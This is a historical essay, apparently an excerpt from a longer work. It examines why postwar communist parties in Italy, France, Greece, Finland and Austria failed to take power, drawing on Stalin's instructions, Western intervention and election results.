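Stalin dropped this policy on the night of 3 March, just before Togliatti went home. According to *The Diary of Georgi Dimitrov, 1933-1949*, Stalin said that communists could join the cabinet and should not demand the king's immediate abdication. He argued that a quarrel between the two camps would weaken Italy, which would suit the British. "A king is no worse than a Mussolini," he added. Togliatti was to follow this line without mentioning the Russians.

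By the end of March Togliatti had won over the party's National Council. Secchia (1975), one of the party's leaders, reprints the argument: the government had power but no authority, because the mass parties stayed out of it, while the popular movement had authority but no power.

Historians disagree about how far Stalin dictated all this. Agarossi and Zaslavsky (2010), in *Stalin and Togliatti*, stress the Italian party's dependence on Moscow and Stalin's willingness to sacrifice its interests. Silvio Pons, in *Stalin and the Italian Communists*, points out that Togliatti had suggested a moderate line in October 1943, and finds that Soviet policy was largely improvised. But Pons thinks the party was in no way independent, so on either account it would hardly have started a revolution against Stalin's wishes.

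When Churchill asked Stalin in October 1944 to restrain the Italian communists, Stalin answered that, unlike in Bulgaria, he had no army in Italy through which to give orders. He said that if he tried, Togliatti might tell him to go to hell. Pons treats this answer as being for show, since Togliatti was already doing what Stalin wanted.

Thorez had his own talk with Stalin on 19 November 1944, the day before he was due to fly home. French communists still had an armed militia and wanted to keep it. According to the Soviet minutes, *Record of the Conversation of Comrade I.V. Stalin* (1944), Stalin told Thorez that the party had not understood how much the situation had changed. France now had a regular army and a government recognized by the Soviet Union and the other Allies, so the party could no longer justify a separate force. It should turn the militia into a political organization, hide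 the weapons and look for allies, even among the Socialists, whom Stalin despised. He warned that if the party's enemies provoked it into a fight, they would strangle it. Stalin was postponing a bid for power more than renouncing one, because he added that the party could use the same alliances to go on the offensive if conditions changed.

Stalin was blunter three years later. In *Record of the Meeting of Comrade I.V. Stalin* (1947), he says that the French communists could not have seized power in 1944, and that British and American troops would have made them lose it if they had. With the Red Army in France, it would have been a "completely different story". He adds that he and his colleagues had even toyed with the idea of reaching Paris. The Yugoslavs had been accusing Thorez of missing his chance, and Stalin may have wanted to reassure him. But what he said is consistent with his advice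 in 1944, when there was no failure to excuse.

Time's *Italy: Doing What Is Possible* says that Togliatti might have taken power after the war if he had risked a civil war, and quotes Stalin's sneer that Togliatti would never make a revolution because "He's a professor." The partisans probably could have taken power in some northern cities, since they freed several of them in April 1945 before Allied troops arrived, but they would have had to fight those troops to keep it.

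Greek communists did fight, and they started from a stronger position than the Italians or the French because their resistance army, ELAS, controlled most of Greece when the Germans withdrew in October 1944. On 3 December police in Athens fired on a demonstration organized by the communists, and ELAS began attacking police stations. British troops fought for the government, Churchill sent reinforcements, and within about five weeks ELAS had lost the city. In February it agreed to disarm. Stalin, who had advised against the fighting, sent no help.

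### Out of government

The French prime minister, Paul Ramadier, dismissed his communist ministers on 5 May 1947 after they voted against his wage policy. Moscow had not planned this. In early June Andrei Zhdanov, by then one of Stalin's closest deputies, wrote to Thorez to express his surprise.

The Italian communists lost their posts the same month, with some American encouragement. Miller (1983), in *Taking Off the Gloves*, reconstructs the sequence from State Department files. On 1 May Secretary of State George Marshall asked his ambassador in Rome whether Prime Minister Alcide De Gasperi, a Christian Democrat, could form a government without the left. De Gasperi replied that nobody could govern Italy without the communists. A week later he resigned, and on 31 May he formed a cabinet without them. The American government endorsed it within two days. By Miller's account, De Gasperi had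 concluded that full American support depended on removing the left from government.

Both parties gave up their ministries peacefully, and Moscow soon criticized them for it. At the Cominform's founding meeting in September 1947, Zhdanov attacked the French and the Italians, mainly for not mobilizing people against the Marshall Plan. Togliatti had expected criticism and told his delegates that if anyone reproached them for not taking power, they should say "that we could not turn Italy into another Greece". The Yugoslavs wanted something like the Greek civil war, but Pons finds that Zhdanov never called for one.

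The French party expressed its new militancy through strikes, which began in Marseille in November and spread to the mines, railways and factories until more than two million people had stopped work. As the strikes spread, Thorez was in Moscow, where Stalin asked him whether the party had weapons. Thorez said it had hidden several depots, and Stalin offered more weapons if they became necessary. Stalin also criticized another French party leader, Jacques Duclos, for telling parliament that nobody would provoke the workers into armed insurrection. An enemy, Stalin said, would not spare the weak and the unarmed. He apparently wanted the French government to think an insurrection was possible, but did not want the party to start one.

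Jules Moch, the Socialist interior minister, called up reservists against the strikes, used troops and riot police to clear mines and stations, and disbanded police companies he thought were under communist influence. On 9 December the strike leaders told people to go back to work. The CGT's non-communist minority then left to form its own federation.

### Italy in the winter of 1947

Time's *Italy: No More Blue Serge* quotes Togliatti as telling a rally in September, "We have 30,000 well-armed partisans at our disposal." He also threatened to fight if the government did not change its ways. Strikes, factory occupations and attacks on police stations followed. The last American troops were due to leave Italy on 14 December, and De Gasperi had asked them to stay until the final day the peace treaty allowed.

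As they left, President Truman warned that the United States would not ignore a threat to Italy's freedom. An earlier draft of the warning had threatened military intervention, but Marshall toned it down, noting that the United States lacked the forces to carry out the threat. A month earlier, the National Security Council, which advises the president, had ruled out using American troops in an Italian civil war.

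The Italian communists did not know this. *The Ambassador in Italy (Dunn) to the Secretary of State* (Dunn, 1947) reports that Eugenio Reale, a senior communist, went to the Italian foreign ministry in some excitement and asked whether the Americans meant to go to war. The ministry's top official said no, but that there were definite limits to what the communists could do. Reale answered that they did not intend to start anything. The official thought the communists were "considerably shaken".

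Dunn heard this secondhand, and there may have been no planned uprising for the warning to deter. That same month Stalin told another party leader, Pietro Secchia, that insurrection should not be on the agenda but that the party must be ready in case of an attack. Pons thinks Stalin was deliberately vague, partly to preserve his own freedom of action.

### The election of 18 April 1948

For a while the left looked likely to win. In January Dunn warned Washington that all signs pointed to a massive victory for the Popular Front, the joint list of communists and Socialists. In February the Front won local elections in Pescara, and polls also favored it.

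On 25 February, communists took control of the government in Prague. The National Security Council feared that the coup would help the Italian left by frightening people into joining the side that seemed to be winning. De Gasperi used it as his main example of what happens to a free country that trusts communists. The coup also helped get the Marshall Plan through Congress, and Truman signed it two weeks before Italians voted.

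American aid paid for part of Italy's bread, and the campaign made sure voters knew it. Dunn went to the docks to greet every hundredth ship carrying American supplies. On 15 March the State Department said aid would stop if the communists won. When the embassy reported that Italians were discounting this, Marshall repeated it himself. The Justice Department announced that it would refuse immigration visas to communists, which mattered in southern Italy, where many families lived on money from relatives in America.

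Italian-Americans wrote to those families too. The idea began in Toledo, Ohio. Generoso Pope, a New York newspaper publisher with a fascist past, promoted it and printed sample letters. About five million Italians a week watched American documentaries and newsreels. Hollywood sent extra copies of *Ninotchka*, a comedy about Soviet officials in Paris. The State Department turned down Frank Sinatra's offer to tour Italy because it thought a tour would be too obvious.

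The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) secretly financed the Christian Democrats and the Social Democrats, who had broken away from the Socialists in 1947. Miller puts the secret funding in the millions of dollars. Moscow also gave the Italian communists money, but Stalin refused their pleas to promise food and economic aid if the left won, saying that this would violate Italian sovereignty. On 20 March the United States, Britain and France proposed returning Trieste, a mostly Italian city that Yugoslavia also claimed, to Italy. Stalin denounced the proposal and left the Italian party to explain this to the voters.

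Pope Pius XII described the election as a choice between Catholicism and atheism. Priests preached against communism, even cloistered nuns went to vote, and Catholic Action, a lay organization, supplied the Christian Democrats' local campaign workers.

Washington also planned for failure. The Joint Chiefs of Staff set up a command in Norfolk, Virginia, to prepare for a possible intervention, and a Marine regiment joined the fleet in the Mediterranean. In March the National Security Council recommended that if the communists won, the United States should support any Italians prepared to resist them, even at the risk of civil war. Truman (1948), in *President Truman to the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)*, ordered faster arms deliveries to Italy even if the proceeds could not legally be used to replace the weapons. George Kennan proposed that De Gasperi ban the Communist Party, which Miller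 calls a virtual prescription for civil war, but Kennan's colleagues persuaded Washington not to pursue the idea.

On 23 March Togliatti asked the Soviet ambassador what Moscow thought of an armed uprising. Molotov answered three days later that an uprising would make sense only if the other side attacked first with military force, and that the Italians should not listen to the Yugoslavs.

| | June 1946 | April 1948 |
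|---|---|---|
| Christian Democrats | 35% | 48.5% |
| Communists and Socialists | 40% (separate lists) | 31% (Popular Front) |
| Social Democrats | Still part of the Socialist Party | 7% |

The Christian Democrats won an absolute majority in parliament. But the parties that had made up the left in 1946, including the Social Democrats, won about 38 percent of the vote, almost as much as before. De Gasperi gained mostly from center and right-wing parties, so the campaign seems to have united the left's opponents more than it won over the left's supporters.

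### The shooting of Togliatti

On 14 July 1948 a young anti-communist shot Togliatti outside parliament and badly wounded him. Behan's *Going Further* describes the general strike that broke out as soon as people heard the news. Nobody had called it, and in some northern cities it came close to an insurrection. Armed former partisans held much of Genoa for a day. More than a dozen people died across the country.

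In his *Telegram to the Central Committee of the Communist Party of Italy*, Stalin (1948) wrote that the Soviet leadership was "shocked" by the crime. But the Italian party's leaders decided against a rising. Togliatti had told his comrades to stay calm, the party sent the same message to its branches, and the unions ended the strike after two days. The leaders had angry workers, hidden weapons and no election to wait for, but the police and army were obeying De Gasperi, and Molotov had told the party in March that Moscow opposed an insurrection.

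### Soviet absence, Western force or too few votes

Three common explanations for the parties' failure are that they had no Soviet troops, that Western forces opposed them, and that most voters did not want them. All three were true in France in 1944, so the French case alone cannot show which of them explains the failure. The first two are especially hard to distinguish because most of Europe had either Soviet or Western troops, though comparing several countries helps a little.

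| | Soviet troops | Western troops | Communist vote | Who held the police | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary, 1945–47 | Yes | No | 17% in 1945 | Communists | Took power |
| Czechoslovakia, Feb. 1948 | Left in 1945; still in neighboring countries | Left in 1945 | 38% in 1946 | Communists | Took power |
| Greece, Dec. 1944 | No | Yes, fighting | No election | Opponents | Lost the battle |
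| France, 1944 | No | Yes | 26% in 1945 | Opponents | Did not try |
| Italy, April 1948 | No | Left in Dec. 1947; fleet nearby | 31% with the Socialists | Opponents | Lost the election |

The Hungarian party had the Red Army behind it and took power without a majority of the votes. The Italian party needed votes because it had given up every other way of taking power, but even a majority might not have been enough, given what Washington was prepared to support if the left won.

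The presence of Western troops best explains why the Italian and French communist parties did not try to seize power in 1944 and 1945. British troops fought the communist-led resistance in Athens in December 1944, which shows what Western troops would have done in Italy and France. Their presence explains less about 1948 because they had gone home by then, although the Italian communists still feared them.

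Czechoslovakia is the hardest case to explain by the presence of Soviet troops, because there were none in the country when the communists took power in February 1948. The communists did, however, run the interior ministry and had armed a workers' militia. When most of the non-communist ministers resigned over the packing of the police, President Beneš gave way within five days. He may have feared a Soviet invasion, and if so, that fear gave the communists coercive backing. The Czechoslovak communists also had force of their own, which Togliatti's party in Italy lacked once De Gasperi had excluded it from the government and banned paramilitary groups.

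### Did political warfare win Italy?

Italy in 1948 looks like a good counterexample to the claim that subversion needs an army. The United States interfered massively in the election, sent no troops to fight, and got the result it wanted. American officials drew roughly this lesson, and the National Security Council gave the CIA blanket authorization for covert operations soon afterward.

But the Americans were helping a government stay in office. De Gasperi was already prime minister, with the police, the army and foreign aid at his disposal, and his party had been the largest in Italy since 1946. Nobody had to take a ministry from someone unwilling to give it up, which is the part of a takeover that seems to need force. May 1947 was closer to a takeover, because American pressure helped remove two parties from the cabinet while some American troops were still in Italy. Even then, the prime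 minister made the change himself and kept his job.

The secret money probably mattered least. Miller credits the victory to American economic aid, the Church and De Gasperi's skill in exploiting the fear of communism, and notes that the Social Democrats did badly despite heavy covert funding. A later draft policy paper by the National Security Council also attributed the victory partly to large-scale aid and moral support. A single election cannot settle how much foreign interference matters, and statistical studies of many elections are better suited to that question.

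The threat to cut off aid is harder to dismiss. It was coercion that didn't require an army. The Americans could make the threat because Italians were already eating American grain, though Marshall had to repeat it before people took it seriously. Moscow also had propaganda, money and a party of two million in Italy, but it would not promise to replace the grain.

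## Finland under the Allied Control Commission, 1944–1948

Unlike the Italian and French communists, the Finnish communists had Soviet soldiers nearby, across the border and, from 1944, at a naval base about twenty kilometers from Helsinki. The communist-led bloc won almost a quarter of the vote in 1945, and a communist ran the interior ministry for three years. Yet by the summer of 1948 the communists were in opposition, and Finland still had the parliament, courts and army it had during the war.

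Rieber (1995), in *Zhdanov in Finland*, treats Finland as an "experimental control" for the communist takeovers in Eastern Europe. Like Hungary and Romania, Finland had lost a war to the Soviet Union, owed it heavy reparations and had a Soviet-run Allied Control Commission, but Soviet troops did not occupy the whole country. Finland is an imperfect control because it also differed in other ways, such as lying off the main route to Germany and having wartime leaders who had answered to a freely elected parliament.

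### The occupation that Stalin dropped

In the summer of 1944, a Soviet commission under Marshal Voroshilov drafted surrender terms for Finland. One member wanted to take the entire Finnish army prisoner. The commission settled on occupying part of the country, at first including Helsinki and the other main industrial towns. Stalin and Molotov struck this out. Rieber found no document explaining why, but thinks they probably expected the Finns to resist, which would have prolonged the war in the north.

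Under the armistice of September 1944, Finland accepted the border of 1940, gave up Petsamo in the far north and leased the Porkkala peninsula to the Soviet Union for a naval base. It also had to drive out the German troops and legalize the Communist Party. The Finns carried out these terms themselves. The commission did not control their press, films or telephones, although the commissions in Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria had the power to do so.

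Andrei Zhdanov, who had helped plan the Winter War, chaired the commission. The other Allies could not restrain him. The United States had no seat because it had never been at war with Finland, and the British representative's previous post had been in the Belgian Congo. But Moscow controlled Zhdanov closely. When he discussed a possible defense pact with President Mannerheim in January 1945, Molotov rebuked him for raising it too soon.

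Some Finnish communists complained that the Soviet tanks should have gone all the way to Helsinki. Zhdanov answered that every step by an independent communist movement "is worth more than hundreds of tanks", but the next four years gave little support to this view.

### What Moscow's levers achieved

Zhdanov hoped to use the armistice to discredit the old political elite. It required Finland to punish war criminals, and the Soviets wanted to include the politicians who had led the country into war in 1941. Prime Minister Juho Paasikivi objected that Finnish law offered no basis for prosecuting them. He then used Soviet pressure to get reluctant conservatives to vote for a special law he had drafted.

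Eight former leaders went on trial, including the wartime president, Risto Ryti. Stalin and Molotov told Zhdanov not to interfere directly with the court, so he had the communists organize demonstrations. The court convicted the defendants by eight votes to seven and gave them short sentences, which it lengthened after Zhdanov protested. All except Ryti were back in public life within ten years. The trial removed some of Moscow's enemies for a while, but the communists gained no power from it.

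Reparations came to $300 million in goods at 1938 prices, or almost $600 million at postwar prices. They gave Moscow a reason to complain about every delay, but Jensen-Eriksen (2018), in *Capitalism under attack*, points out that they also gave Moscow a reason to keep Finnish factories running. The Soviets and the Finnish communist leaders therefore discouraged strikes and at first did not press for nationalization. When the communists began campaigning for it in the spring of 1946, the Social Democrats were losing interest. Väinö Leskinen, one of their leaders, visited Czechoslovakia a year later and noticed that nationalization was strengthening the communists there.

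The interior ministry looked like the most promising means of a takeover. Yrjö Leino, who had worked in the communist underground during the war, became minister after the March 1945 election. He put a left-wing ally in charge of the State Police, the country's security service, with the Communist Party's chairman as deputy. Jensen-Eriksen writes that Leino turned the State Police into a communist organization, although in 1946 Zhdanov was still calling it "a den of fascists". Zhdanov used the word "fascists" loosely, and he was angry that the police had failed to control an anti-Soviet demonstration on May Day. In any case, the regular police stayed outside communist control.

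The army's high command also stayed in place, despite a serious scandal. During demobilization, officers had hidden weapons around the country in case the communists tried to seize power. Leino had 564 people arrested, including several generals, but the courts acquitted most of the generals. Harriman, the American ambassador in Moscow, could not understand why the Soviets reacted so mildly, and said that anywhere else in Eastern Europe "a lot of blood would certainly have flowed".

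Moscow had more success influencing Finland's foreign policy. In 1947 it held back its ratification of the peace treaty until Finland had declined to take part in the Marshall Plan talks. Paasikivi, who had become president the year before, gave in reluctantly. The Soviets ratified the treaty in September, and the commission left.

### The treaty of April 1948

The Soviet Union now wanted a military pact. According to Rentola's *YYA and the fear of a coup in spring 1948* (jkpaasikivi.fi), a new Soviet ambassador, General Savonenkov, arrived with orders to wear his uniform and invite Paasikivi to Moscow without saying why. Stalin liked weaker states to ask him for a treaty so that he could dictate the terms, but Paasikivi refused to go to Moscow.

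On 22 February 1948, three days before the communists took control in Prague, Stalin had to propose a treaty himself, writing to Paasikivi to suggest one like those he had just made with Hungary and Romania. Paasikivi spent two weeks consulting experts and the parties in parliament, where a majority would probably have voted against talks. On 9 March he agreed to negotiate, but insisted that parliament approve the result. He sent a delegation to Moscow and stayed in Helsinki, claiming to be too old to travel. As a result, nobody in Moscow could pressure him in person, and the delegates had to refer every decision back to him.

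On 26 March Molotov told the Finnish prime minister, Mauno Pekkala, that they could work from a Finnish draft. The two countries signed the treaty on 6 April. Ekedahl (1972), in *"Finlandization" in Action*, a CIA study, compares it with the Soviet model:

| | Hungary and Romania | Finland |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation with Moscow | On political questions, in peace and war | Only on military aid against an attack |
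| When the duty to fight applies | Automatically, if war comes | If Germany or its ally attacks Finland, or attacks the Soviet Union through Finland |
| Where Finland must fight | — | Only on its own territory |
| Soviet military help | Automatic | Only if both governments agree |

In the treaty's preamble, the two governments mentioned Finland's wish to stay out of conflicts between the great powers. At the dinner after the signing, Urho Kekkonen, one of the Finnish negotiators, joked that the treaty was Paasikivi's dictate.

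Paasikivi had bargained down the loss from giving in (L in the yielding condition) until parliament could accept it. Stalin may not have felt he was giving up much. His intelligence service had told him that two senior Finnish generals thought Finland would have to side with the Soviet Union in any major war. Rentola writes that Stalin trusted this information because he had learned it in secret.

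### Was there a plan for a coup?

While the talks went on, rumors spread that Finland would be next after Czechoslovakia. Rentola finds that Moscow had a second plan in case Paasikivi could not be persuaded. Zhdanov and Georgi Malenkov summoned the Finnish communist leaders and told them to launch a political offensive to win 101 seats, a majority in parliament, for themselves and their allies. Hertta Kuusinen, Otto Kuusinen's daughter and Leino's wife, said that winning a majority would take a hundred years at the current rate.

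A memorandum written with the help of Soviet intelligence outlined a faster way to take power, based on the Hungarian model. The State Police would arrest leading opponents for conspiring with the West, starting with Leskinen and another Social Democrat, and an election would then confirm the shift in power. The party set up "groups" to support the operation, and the State Police gave Leino forged evidence of a right-wing conspiracy that would justify arrests.

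Leino, whom Moscow already suspected of nationalism and wanted out of office, did not go along. On 9 March he hinted to the army's commander, Aarne Sihvo, that something might be coming. The army, the regular police and a network of Social Democrats took precautions. These peaked on the night before parliament discussed the treaty on 27 April, but no coup took place.

Kevin Devlin wrote in *The Anatomy of Communist Takeovers* that the Finnish communists "made no serious effort to seize power". Ekedahl had argued three years earlier that the communists organized strikes and rallies to prepare for a coup, and that the discovery of their arms caches in April stopped it. Neither Rieber nor Rentola describes any communist caches in 1948, and Ekedahl may have mistaken the weapons hidden by the army officers for communist ones.

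Rieber found no evidence of a conspiracy in Zhdanov's papers, and writes that Paasikivi used the rumors to put the security forces on alert. But the collection lacks nearly all of Stalin's and Molotov's letters to Zhdanov, which were in another archive that was closed. Rentola's memorandum is therefore stronger evidence than Rieber's negative finding. James Rodgers notes in his *History Today* review of Rentola's *How Finland Survived Stalin* that Western historians can no longer use the Russian archives, so others will have trouble checking the memorandum.

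Devlin and Rentola can both be right, since Moscow may have prepared a coup that the Finnish communists never attempted. According to *Stalinism Revisited*, the Soviet Union considered helping to set up a communist regime in Finland but decided not to move directly against the government. In her review of Rentola's book for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Una Bergmane reports his judgment that a Soviet-backed attempt would very probably have followed if Finland had refused the treaty. But Rentola thinks that putting the communists in power would have taken substantial military action.

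### Leino's dismissal and the July election

Parliament passed a vote of no confidence in Leino on 20 May. In 1945, on the commission's orders, he had handed twenty people over to the Soviets, some of them Finnish citizens, without consulting the cabinet. He refused to resign, so Paasikivi dismissed him. Moscow had been demanding his removal since January, but had wanted a more reliable communist in his place.

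About 100,000 people went on strike in protest. The party soon accepted a compromise, and Hertta Kuusinen wrote to her father in Moscow that it had taken the advice it received "with aching hearts".

Before the July election, the Soviets canceled half of the reparations Finland still owed. They also fired the heavy guns of their Porkkala base, which Ekedahl interprets as an attempt to frighten voters. Neither seems to have helped the communist-led bloc, which lost eleven seats by Rieber's count and thirteen by Rentola's. The bloc demanded as many ministries as before, but the Social Democrats refused and formed a minority government without it. That government lasted until 1950 despite Soviet economic pressure. The communist-led State Police ceased to exist at the end of 1948, and the service that replaced it took over its files but none of its staff.

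### Why Finland kept its government

Rieber puts much of the responsibility on the Finnish communists. Zhdanov found them timid. He kept urging them to propose a big land reform, and they kept telling him they were not ready. They also had no leader as capable as Tito, and Finland lacked the great landlords and ethnic hatreds that helped communist parties elsewhere.

But the Hungarian communists did worse in a free election than the Finnish communists and still took power. The Finnish party's weakness kept it from power because no occupying army was there to make up for it. The lack of an occupation also helps explain that weakness. The Red Army had no chance to promote the exiles who came home from the Soviet Union, and most voters still regarded the old parties as legitimate.

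The evidence suggests that Stalin would have taken more from Finland if he could have done so easily. Rentola finds that by 1948 he regretted not having occupied the country in 1944. Zhdanov gave the Finnish communists much the same advice on coalitions, land and the police as other communist parties received, and Rieber concludes that Finland was exceptional in its outcome rather than in Soviet intentions. Stalin may still have wanted less from Finland than from other countries. Paasikivi believed that the Soviet interest was defensive and came down to the safety of Leningrad, and Stalin, who considered Paasikivi a realist, resisted Zhdanov's attempts to discredit him.

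The Winter War had shown Stalin that occupying Finland would not be easy. Rieber objects that other gallant peoples fared worse than the Finns. They did, but the Red Army was already in most of their countries when the fighting with Germany ended. The memory of 1939–40 probably mattered most in 1944, when Stalin had to decide whether an occupation was worth the troops. It also made later Finnish threats easier to believe. In the late summer of 1948, Hertta Kuusinen and other deputies complained to Paasikivi that people had been frightened with the fate of Czechoslovakia. Paasikivi lost his temper and said that if the Soviets wanted to do that to Finland, "they will first have to kill half a million Finns and me".

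An attack on Finland might also have pushed neutral Sweden toward the West, where Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had formed a defense pact on 17 March 1948. Ekedahl and Rentola both take this possibility seriously. Molotov accepted a Finnish draft nine days after the pact, which is consistent with Soviet concern about Sweden. But Stalin had many other problems that spring, including his quarrel with Yugoslavia, so the effect of that concern alone is hard to isolate.

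Paasikivi's concessions gave Stalin an easier way to get security. Paasikivi also avoided appealing to Washington or London, which Rieber thinks kept Finland from becoming a test of prestige between the great powers. Bergmane argues that Rentola pays too little attention to how adapting to Soviet wishes limited Finnish sovereignty. The limits tightened in 1958, when Moscow used trade reprisals and a press campaign to bring down a Finnish government it disliked. Ekedahl dates a de facto Soviet veto over Finnish cabinets from then.

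The Soviet forces nearby gave Moscow a good deal of influence over Finland's foreign policy but did not bring a communist government to power. Czechoslovakia had no Soviet troops on its soil in February 1948 either, but its communists had armed men of their own. The Finnish communists had only the State Police, while the army and the regular police obeyed Paasikivi. To change the regime, Stalin would probably have had to send in the Red Army.

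## Soviet-occupied Austria, 1945–1955

Unlike Finland, which had the Red Army next door, Austria had Soviet troops in its capital. They took Vienna in April 1945, held it alone until late summer and stayed in eastern Austria for ten years. For most of 1945 a communist ran the interior ministry. Yet the Communist Party never won much more than 5 percent in a national election, and Austria was a parliamentary democracy when the occupation ended. Austria is the main evidence that a Soviet occupation was not enough for a communist takeover.

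### Renner's government

On 2 April 1945 Stalin telephoned Dimitrov and asked for trustworthy Austrians to send home. The next day Karl Renner, a retired Social Democrat who had been the Austrian republic's first chancellor after the First World War, approached a Soviet officer and offered to help rebuild the country. Although Renner had publicly welcomed the Anschluss, Germany's annexation of Austria in 1938, Stalin told his commander to "trust him". Mueller (2017) draws on Russian archives in *The USSR and the Fate of Austrian Communism 1944-1956* and thinks Stalin wanted a government acceptable to the Western Allies in place before their armies arrived.

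The communists had drafted their own program in Moscow. They planned a bloc in which no party would act independently, and they wanted the ministries of the interior, education and the economy. Renner at first refused to give them three of the twelve government posts, but a Soviet political officer seems to have changed his mind. In the government that took office at the end of April, Franz Honner ran the interior ministry and Ernst Fischer the education ministry. The party's leader, Johann Koplenig, became one of Renner's deputies. Soviet officers also appointed communists to more than half the posts of district mayor and district police officer in Vienna.

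This looked like another puppet government to the Western Allies, who withheld recognition until October (Bischof 2000, *Restoration, Not Renewal*). But as safeguards, Renner had given every minister two deputies, one from each of the other parties, and required the cabinet to decide unanimously. When it could not agree, he claimed the right to decide himself. He used this right to restore the prewar constitution. The communists wanted one closer to those of Eastern Europe but could only file a protest. They filled the police with their own people, but the Socialists and the conservative People's Party blocked them on most other matters.

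### The election of 25 November 1945

*The United States Political Adviser for Austrian Affairs (Erhardt) to the Secretary* (1945), a cable sent four days before the vote, reported that most experienced observers expected the communists to get 10 to 15 percent, though some guessed as high as 20. Erhardt thought the communists would hold the balance of power in parliament.

The Communists won 5.4 percent of the vote and 4 of the 165 seats in Austria's 1945 election. The People's Party won 85 seats and the Socialists 76, according to the Library of Congress's *The 1945 Election and Consolidation of the Austrian Government*.

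Soviet soldiers' behavior explains much of this. In the National WWII Museum's *The Soviet Occupation of Austria*, the historian Vojin Majstorović cites an estimate that they raped between 70,000 and 100,000 women in Vienna alone. Commanders had ordered the troops to respect Austrians as Hitler's first victims, but few soldiers believed this, and officers often looted too. The communists' opponents used the army's reputation against them with a poster that read "Those who love the Red Army vote for the KPÖ!", using the party's German abbreviation. The army had helped the communists into the ministries, but it also lost them votes. In the yielding condition, it raised L, because Austrians had seen something of what Soviet rule might mean.

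Rapes by Soviet troops cannot fully explain the Austrian communists' poor election result, since Soviet troops also committed many rapes in Hungary, where the communists won 17 percent of the vote the same month. The Austrian Communist Party had been tiny before the war, and most workers were loyal to the Socialists. Communist leaders told Stalin that the overwhelming majority of Austrians had not fought against fascism or the war.

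Moscow had accepted the election because the Western powers made it a condition of recognizing Renner's government, and because Renner promised to continue the coalition afterward. Moscow also expected a better result. Rigging the count would have been difficult with three Western armies in the country, and there is little sign that anyone tried. Two American intelligence officers wrote that there was less fraud than one expected in New York or Chicago, according to the notes to *The Soviet Union and the Renner Government of Austria, April–November 1945* (1987).

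The Soviets were still shocked. They ordered some communist mayors and officials to stay in their posts when they should have resigned. In Germany they warned the communist leaders, "elections – danger – Austria", and sped up the campaign to merge the Social Democrats into the Communist Party. The Austrian communists lost the interior ministry and kept only one post, the ministry for electricity.

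### Four armies and a weaker veto

By then the Soviets no longer occupied Vienna alone. The four powers had agreed in July 1945 to divide Austria into zones. The Soviet zone in the northeast had about 1.5 million people. Vienna lay inside it, but each power occupied some of the city's districts, and all four shared the center.

At first each power could also block Austrian laws, because the Allied Council, the occupiers' joint governing body, had to approve them unanimously. The Control Agreement of 28 June 1946, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Austria (Allied Control)* (1946), let ordinary laws take effect unless the council objected within 31 days. An objection had to be unanimous, so one power could no longer stop an ordinary law by itself. Constitutional laws still needed the council's written approval.

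According to the Library of Congress account, the Soviets gave up most of their veto because they hoped to make an oil deal with Austria and did not want the other powers to be able to block it. Within weeks, they confiscated German-owned property in their zone, including the oil industry, and the Austrian parliament responded by nationalizing it. The Soviets tried to veto the nationalization law, but the other Allies would not treat it as a constitutional law. By 1953, more than 550 laws had taken effect over Soviet objections.

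The Soviets were able to ignore the nationalization law in their own zone. They ran the confiscated firms through a holding company, USIA, which employed about 50,000 people. Workers there faced pressure to join the Communist Party or lose their jobs, and by 1954 about 60 percent belonged to the party or its allies. But the Communists' share of the national vote was slightly lower in 1949 and 1953 than in 1945.

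In the early summer of 1947 Fischer tried to use the occupation more directly. He secretly told the other two parties that Stalin would never grant Austria the peace treaty that would end the occupation unless the government took in more ministers friendly to Moscow. The talks became public a few days after communists forced out the Hungarian prime minister. The other parties refused, and the episode seems to have drawn them closer together. Mueller writes that "nobody really cared" when the communists left the coalition in November.

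### The proposal to divide Austria

The party's leaders now feared that a treaty would send their Soviet protectors home. In October 1947 Honner and the party secretary, Friedl Fürnberg, met a Soviet official secretly in Budapest and raised the possibility of dividing Austria, which would leave their party in charge of the eastern part. They also planned to consult Tito, who seems to have liked the idea.

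Moscow summoned Koplenig and Fürnberg in February 1948. Zhdanov, who had by then left Finland, told them he had learned that they thought dividing Austria "would be better than any other alternative", and that this was unacceptable. Fürnberg argued that division would be best if the occupation could not be ended. Zhdanov did not give way. He assured them that Austria would one day be in communist hands, but did not say how.

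The refusal came less than two weeks before the communists took control in Prague, so Moscow was still willing to back takeovers. Mueller suggests several reasons for it. Eastern Austria was too small and poor to survive as a state, the western part might join West Germany, and Stalin was already quarreling with Tito. None of these reasons implies that Stalin was content with a non-communist Austria. He may have valued a chance at the whole country more than control of half of it.

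### The strikes of 1950

In September 1950, the government and the unions secretly negotiated a wage and price agreement that raised wages by 10 percent and food prices by much more than many workers thought fair. The communist newspaper published the details on 23 September. In *Austria 1950*, Lewis (2000) uses police reports and cabinet papers to reconstruct what followed.

The strikes began two days later in Linz, in the American zone. Many workers at the steelworks there were strongly anti-communist Sudeten Germans, and most had voted for a right-wing party in the works council elections. On 26 September about 16,000 people marched toward the chancellor's office in Vienna. The communists then suspended the strike for several days to hold a conference, where their leaders disagreed about whether to continue. They called a general strike for 4 October, but fewer than 5 percent of workers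 joined it, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Communist Call for Strike in Austria Fails* (1950). Franz Olah, the building workers' leader, sent men with clubs against the strikers' barricades, and the strike ended within two days.

The Soviet authorities helped the strikers. On 26 September they refused to let 1,000 Austrian police move from the Soviet zone into central Vienna. When police retook the post office in Wiener Neustadt, south of the capital, the local Soviet commandant ordered them to give it back to the strikers. USIA trucks transported strikers. But Soviet troops did not join in, and USIA managers complained about lost production. Mueller also cites a Politburo order forbidding Austrian measures against strikers, but it dates from 25 October, so it could only have protected them from punishment after the strike.

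The government told Austrians that they had defeated an attempted coup. On 12 October Chancellor Leopold Figl told a British minister that the communists had planned to cut off Vienna and force him at gunpoint to announce his resignation on the radio. Lewis found that the cabinet had met three times during the strikes without discussing a coup. On 5 October Oskar Helmer, the Socialist interior minister, told his colleagues that if the Russians had been serious, they would have seized the railway stations and government offices as well. The coup story drew attention away from an unpopular agreement, justified a purge of communists from the police and unions, and helped Austria ask Washington for more aid.

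Some of the fear was real. American sources reported that Figl asked for US intervention on the first day of the Vienna protests. Lewis also concedes that she could not rule out a plan to seize power without full access to the Soviet and Austrian party files. Still, a party that wanted to seize power would be unlikely to have let the strikes start without it and then suspended them for a week.

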